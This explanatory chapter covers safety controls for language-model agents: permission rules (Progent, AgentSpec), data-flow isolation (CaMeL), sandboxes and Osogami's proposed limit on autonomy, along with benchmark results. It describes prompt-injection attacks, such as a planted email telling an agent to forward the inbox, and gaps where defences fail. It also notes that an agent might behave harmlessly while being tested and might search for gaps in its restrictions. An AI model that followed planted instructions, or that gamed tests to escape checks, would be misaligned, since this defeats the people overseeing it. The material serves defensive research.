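A sufficiently cautious blocker may not let the agent do anything. Suppose it considers 1,000 plausible theories, each predicting unacceptable harm from a different random 1% of actions. Only about 0.004% of actions would be acceptable under every theory. Real theories' predictions overlap much more than this, but a low limit on risk makes the problem worse. If an agent acts once a second and the designers accept one catastrophe in a thousand years, the average risk per action has to be below about 1 in 30 billion, and few theories of how an office works would assign so low a risk to sending an email.

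Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that if such a system fails, it will most likely be by doing nothing, but argue that people can specify some valuable tasks tightly enough to avoid this. For example, robots could install solar panels under rules that forbid them to hurt animals or make irreversible changes to existing structures, and allow them to speak to people only from a script. The robots need relatively few kinds of action and most of their effects are local, so there are fewer ways for a plausible theory to predict disaster.

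This reply is convincing for solar panels, but staying below a limit on catastrophes doesn't make the result good. The robots could obey every rule and still put the panels where nobody wants them. A system might also reduce the predicted risk by forcing events along a single predictable path, leaving people little choice about what happens next. Designers could penalise it for controlling more than the task requires, or give it goals that expire after a fixed time, though expiring goals would require a separate guarantee about what happens after the deadline.

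The reply also doesn't help much if the task is open-ended. "Copy these folders to the archive and delete nothing" is easy to specify, and if the blocker stops the agent, somebody can copy the folders by hand. "Keep the server running" could require almost any command, and a blocker that rejects every command would let the disk fill up.

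## Tools, permissions and run length in language-model agents

People already give language-model agents open-ended jobs, such as keeping a server running. Nobody can compute a safe set for a whole office or company network, so owners limit which tools an agent has, what it can do with each one, and how long it can work before a person checks the results.

### How text becomes an action

A language model produces only text. The software around it scans that text for *tool calls*, which consist of a tool's name and arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. Each tool call is an action in the sense of a Markov decision process. A message to the user is also an action, since the user may act on it, but permission systems mostly check tool calls.

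If every tool is narrow, designers can review them one at a time. *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark behind most of the results below, has 70 tools for jobs such as email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In a payment, the recipient and the amount are the arguments that matter most, and a simple rule can limit both.

A command line is a single tool, but its argument can be any text. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands. Most are meaningless, but nobody could list all the harmful ones. A command can also run a program that the agent has just written, and someone reading only the command would learn almost nothing about what will happen. With a command line, the reachable set includes nearly everything the agent's account can do on that computer.

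Designers can avoid this problem by restricting what a command can affect instead of which commands the agent can run. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares the two approaches. A check on the proposed call can use only the text of the command. An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, ignores the text but controls which files and network connections the command can reach. If the server's backups are read-only inside the sandbox, the agent can't delete them with any command unless the sandbox has a flaw.

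### One request through the checks

Researchers usually test permission systems with *prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction in an email or web page and the agent mistakes it for part of its task. The results are also relevant to other failures, because a rule blocks a tool call regardless of why the agent made it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) follows one request through a system that combines an allowlist of tools with rules on their arguments. The system blocks any call that no rule permits.

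1. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. A language model writes the initial rules from this request alone, and they permit only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools, so the model proposes rules for them. This widens the agent's permissions, so it requires approval.
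3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to permit messages only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails. One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent tries to obey. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message.
5. The agent carries on and posts the summary to Slack, as the rules permit.

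The planted instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules, which would then propose to permit sending email. Progent therefore uses a *solver*, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a list of rules *P* permits, a new list *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates to this set needed approval, so the agent asked far less often than if it had needed approval for every call. But the guarantee depends on people refusing bad requests, and a destructive request can sound sensible, as one did to Grigorev.

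AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) works more like a blocklist, in that an action goes ahead if no rule applies to it. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule could check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or have the language model review its plan.

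Enforcing some rules requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on payments to each recipient. With a cap of $500, an agent can make five transfers of $100 to the same person, but a sixth that day breaks the rule even though it is identical to the others. The check needs only a running total for each recipient and day. A rule against emailing personal information is harder to enforce because a program has to judge what counts as personal and will sometimes be wrong. Blocking a call also changes what the agent tries next, so Ray warns that a check's error rates may differ from those measured on recorded runs once it starts blocking calls.

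### Planning without reading the data

Progent blocks a harmful call after the planted text has influenced the agent. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is meant to keep such text from influencing the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. A second model reads emails and documents when the program needs it to, but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it can use this record to enforce a rule such as "don't send private data to anyone without permission to read it".

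An outsider's text can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program pays an invoice when the supplier's website lists it as due, whoever controls the website can trigger the payment. But the text can't add a tool call to the program.

This protection limits which tasks the agent can do. In the Slack example, the to-do list that determines the plan is in an email. A planner that never reads emails has no information that the job involves Slack, so it can't write the right program.

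CaMeL also protects only one agent at a time. If one agent passes work to another, text that the first agent treated as data can reach the second as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a successor that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested both systems on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each job, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL and none with the successor.

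### Harm prevented and tasks lost

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it automatically approved every request for wider permissions, which Shi and colleagues consider the worst case. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent doesn't address attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose one product over another.

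Singh and Srinivasa report that Progent only slightly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the share rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer agents were diverted from their work. The figures under attack may be too low for every system, because *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in one AgentDojo task the planted text replaces the bill that the agent has to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

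Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec rules on a coding agent told to write 25 kinds of risky program. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. Of the 89 they didn't flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was told to write. Without those 58, the rules caught 91%. Wang and colleagues judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably catch a smaller share of risks that nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, they caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

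In a separate test, an agent controlling a household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, it carried out 79% of the instructions in the category where it complied most often. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Restrictions sometimes interfere much more with legitimate tasks. *SPA* (2026) tested a system that, like CaMeL, tracks where data come from. Turning tracking on reduced successful attacks from only 4 of 949 to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most stops occurred because the agent needed to pass data it had read to a more sensitive tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) restricted payments to a list of known payees, which blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one.

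| Restriction | Test | Harm without it | Harm with it | Tasks done without it | Tasks done with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentSpec | household robot, breakages | 78.6% | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | – | near zero | 84% | 77% |
| Data tracking in *SPA* | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Known payees in *aiAuthZ* | 20 banking attacks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

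The tests used different models, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The results do suggest that a restriction barely hinders an agent that rarely needs what it blocks, but hinders it a lot when ordinary work looks like an attack. In the last two rows, the models already resisted nearly all the attacks, so the restrictions had little left to prevent. They could still help against catastrophes. Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that even when none of 949 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%, which is far too high if a single success would be irreversible.

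Better models may lose less performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Its successor lowered the success rate of those two by less than one point more than CaMeL did.

Attacks can also cause harm that a benchmark doesn't count, even when their measured success rate is zero. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into checks on tool calls. In the banking tasks, the system reduced the measured success rate of attacks on two models from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine runs of the office tasks, one model deleted things on an attacker's orders.

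*Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent that itself works against its owner. The researchers inserted a harmful call directly into each run, as if an attacker had complete control of the model. The restrictions failed in 18 of 609 cases, including four in which the designers had left a dangerous combination of actions out of the rules. A capable agent might get past the restrictions more often than these fixed calls did, because it could search for such gaps.

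Sandboxes can also block useful work along with attacks. Singh and Srinivasa ran a small language model in a sandbox without network access and observed no harm from any attack, but the model completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another. All the failed runs required an upload. When a program outside the sandbox delivered uploads to an approved address, the agent could complete these tasks again, but secrets could leave by the same route because nothing checked what the uploads contained.

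Most of these results come from short, predictable jobs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it reads later. In real work, many such instructions are helpful, such as a request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions, and tested ten defences on them. Nearly all the defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Agents restricted by Progent completed far fewer tasks than unrestricted agents, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), the reported success rate with CaMeL was zero for both attacks and tasks.

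OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which restrictions on their own agents also failed outside benchmarks.

### Limiting the number of actions

All these rules depend on somebody knowing which calls are dangerous. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes an *autonomy limit*, which requires much less knowledge. It caps the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a human must intervene.

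Osogami argues that designers can leave out of an agent's tools any action that would be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances, but a long sequence of them could gradually produce a state in which the next ordinary action does enormous damage. Shields and impact measures address this by judging each action in the state where the agent takes it. For a global catastrophe, though, nobody can observe the full state of the world or say which parts of it to watch. The agent's own actions are much easier to record and count.

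Under this proposal, a developer would give a regulator a list of the actions an agent may take, a proposed limit, and evidence that shorter runs are safe. An agent that reached its limit could consult a person and continue under supervision. If several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone intending it. He wants the proposal to supplement existing limits on the computing power used to train a model, which don't account for what an agent gains by planning while it works.

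Small risks accumulate over the actions in a run, as they do over repeated tasks. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that a run of 1,000 actions causes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Risk per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

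The assumption of independence matters. If instead one agent in 1,000 has a defect that makes it cause a catastrophe with its first action, and the rest never cause one, the risk is still 0.1% for the first action but does not grow with the length of the run.

An autonomy limit doesn't necessarily reduce the accumulated risk. Ten runs of 100 actions contain as many actions as one run of 1,000, so if the actions' risks are independent, the total risk is still 63%. The limit helps if the person who intervenes ends the job early or fixes a problem that has been building up. It is therefore most useful against harm that takes many steps, and does little to prevent harm from a single destructive command.

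### From *T* − 1 actions to *T*

To set the limit, Osogami distinguishes "acceptable" runs, which have a low risk, from "strongly acceptable" ones, which have a very low risk. Runs of *T* actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all runs of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. For example, a good record with runs of 99 actions would justify allowing 100. People would then have to use runs of 100 for a while and find that they are strongly acceptable too before allowing 101.

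In the server example, suppose there is no nightly clean-up, so the files are lost only if the agent skips the backup and then deletes them. No one-action run loses any data, whether the agent makes the backup or skips it. If "safe" means only that nothing bad has happened, every one-action run counts as safe, even though a two-action run can destroy all the files.

Osogami rules this out by also assuming that runs of *T* − 1 actions end in a state from which any single permitted action is safe. Skipping the backup violates this assumption, so the perfect record wouldn't justify a second action. But checking the assumption requires some knowledge of the state, and the reason for counting actions was that nobody can observe the state. Testers could wait after each run to see whether harm appears. That would reveal a danger like the nightly clean-up, which needs no further action from the agent,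 but not one that depends on the agent's next action.

An appendix to the paper states the idea mathematically. An unknown function *g* measures how dangerous a run *z* is, and the run is acceptable if *g*(*z*) ≤ 0. The assumption is that

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z′*),

where *d* is the distance between two runs. If *g* is at most −1 for one run, it is at most 0 for any run within a distance of 1. Osogami suggests that *d* could simply be the difference in length. But two runs of the same length would then have a distance of zero, so they would have to be equally dangerous. Archiving 100 files would be no safer than deleting 100 files.

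The assumption makes more sense if *g* describes the most dangerous run of each length. It then means that the worst run of 100 actions can be only slightly worse than the worst run of 99. That may be true of some jobs, but the evidence from shorter runs was supposed to establish it.

Osogami accepts that his assumptions need testing and offers the limit only as a starting point. Testing them would be difficult because testers would see only the runs the agent happened to choose, a tiny fraction of those possible. He also warns that an agent might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over. Such an agent would build up a good record and earn a longer limit.

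### What to count, and how far to count

Counting an agent's actions is of little use unless each action is small. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not every word the model writes. But an agent with a command line can delete a thousand files with one command. Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for designers to check individually. That would rule out any coding agent with an unrestricted command line. A sandbox might make the proposal workable for such agents by limiting the damage one command can do.

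Li and colleagues report an average of 3.5 steps per task in AgentDojo and 7.1 in their own benchmark, so a limit of 10 would seldom interrupt tasks in either. But under the same limit, an agent that needed 500 tool calls would have to stop 49 times, and a person who had to review its work that often might start approving it without reading it.

Raising the limit one action at a time could also be very slow. If each increase required a week of observation, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 990 weeks, or about 19 years. Increases of 10% would take 49 weeks, but each would rely on a stronger assumption about how quickly the danger grows with run length. Osogami intends his proposal to slow the growth of agents' autonomy, and he argues this would encourage research into making agents easier to control.
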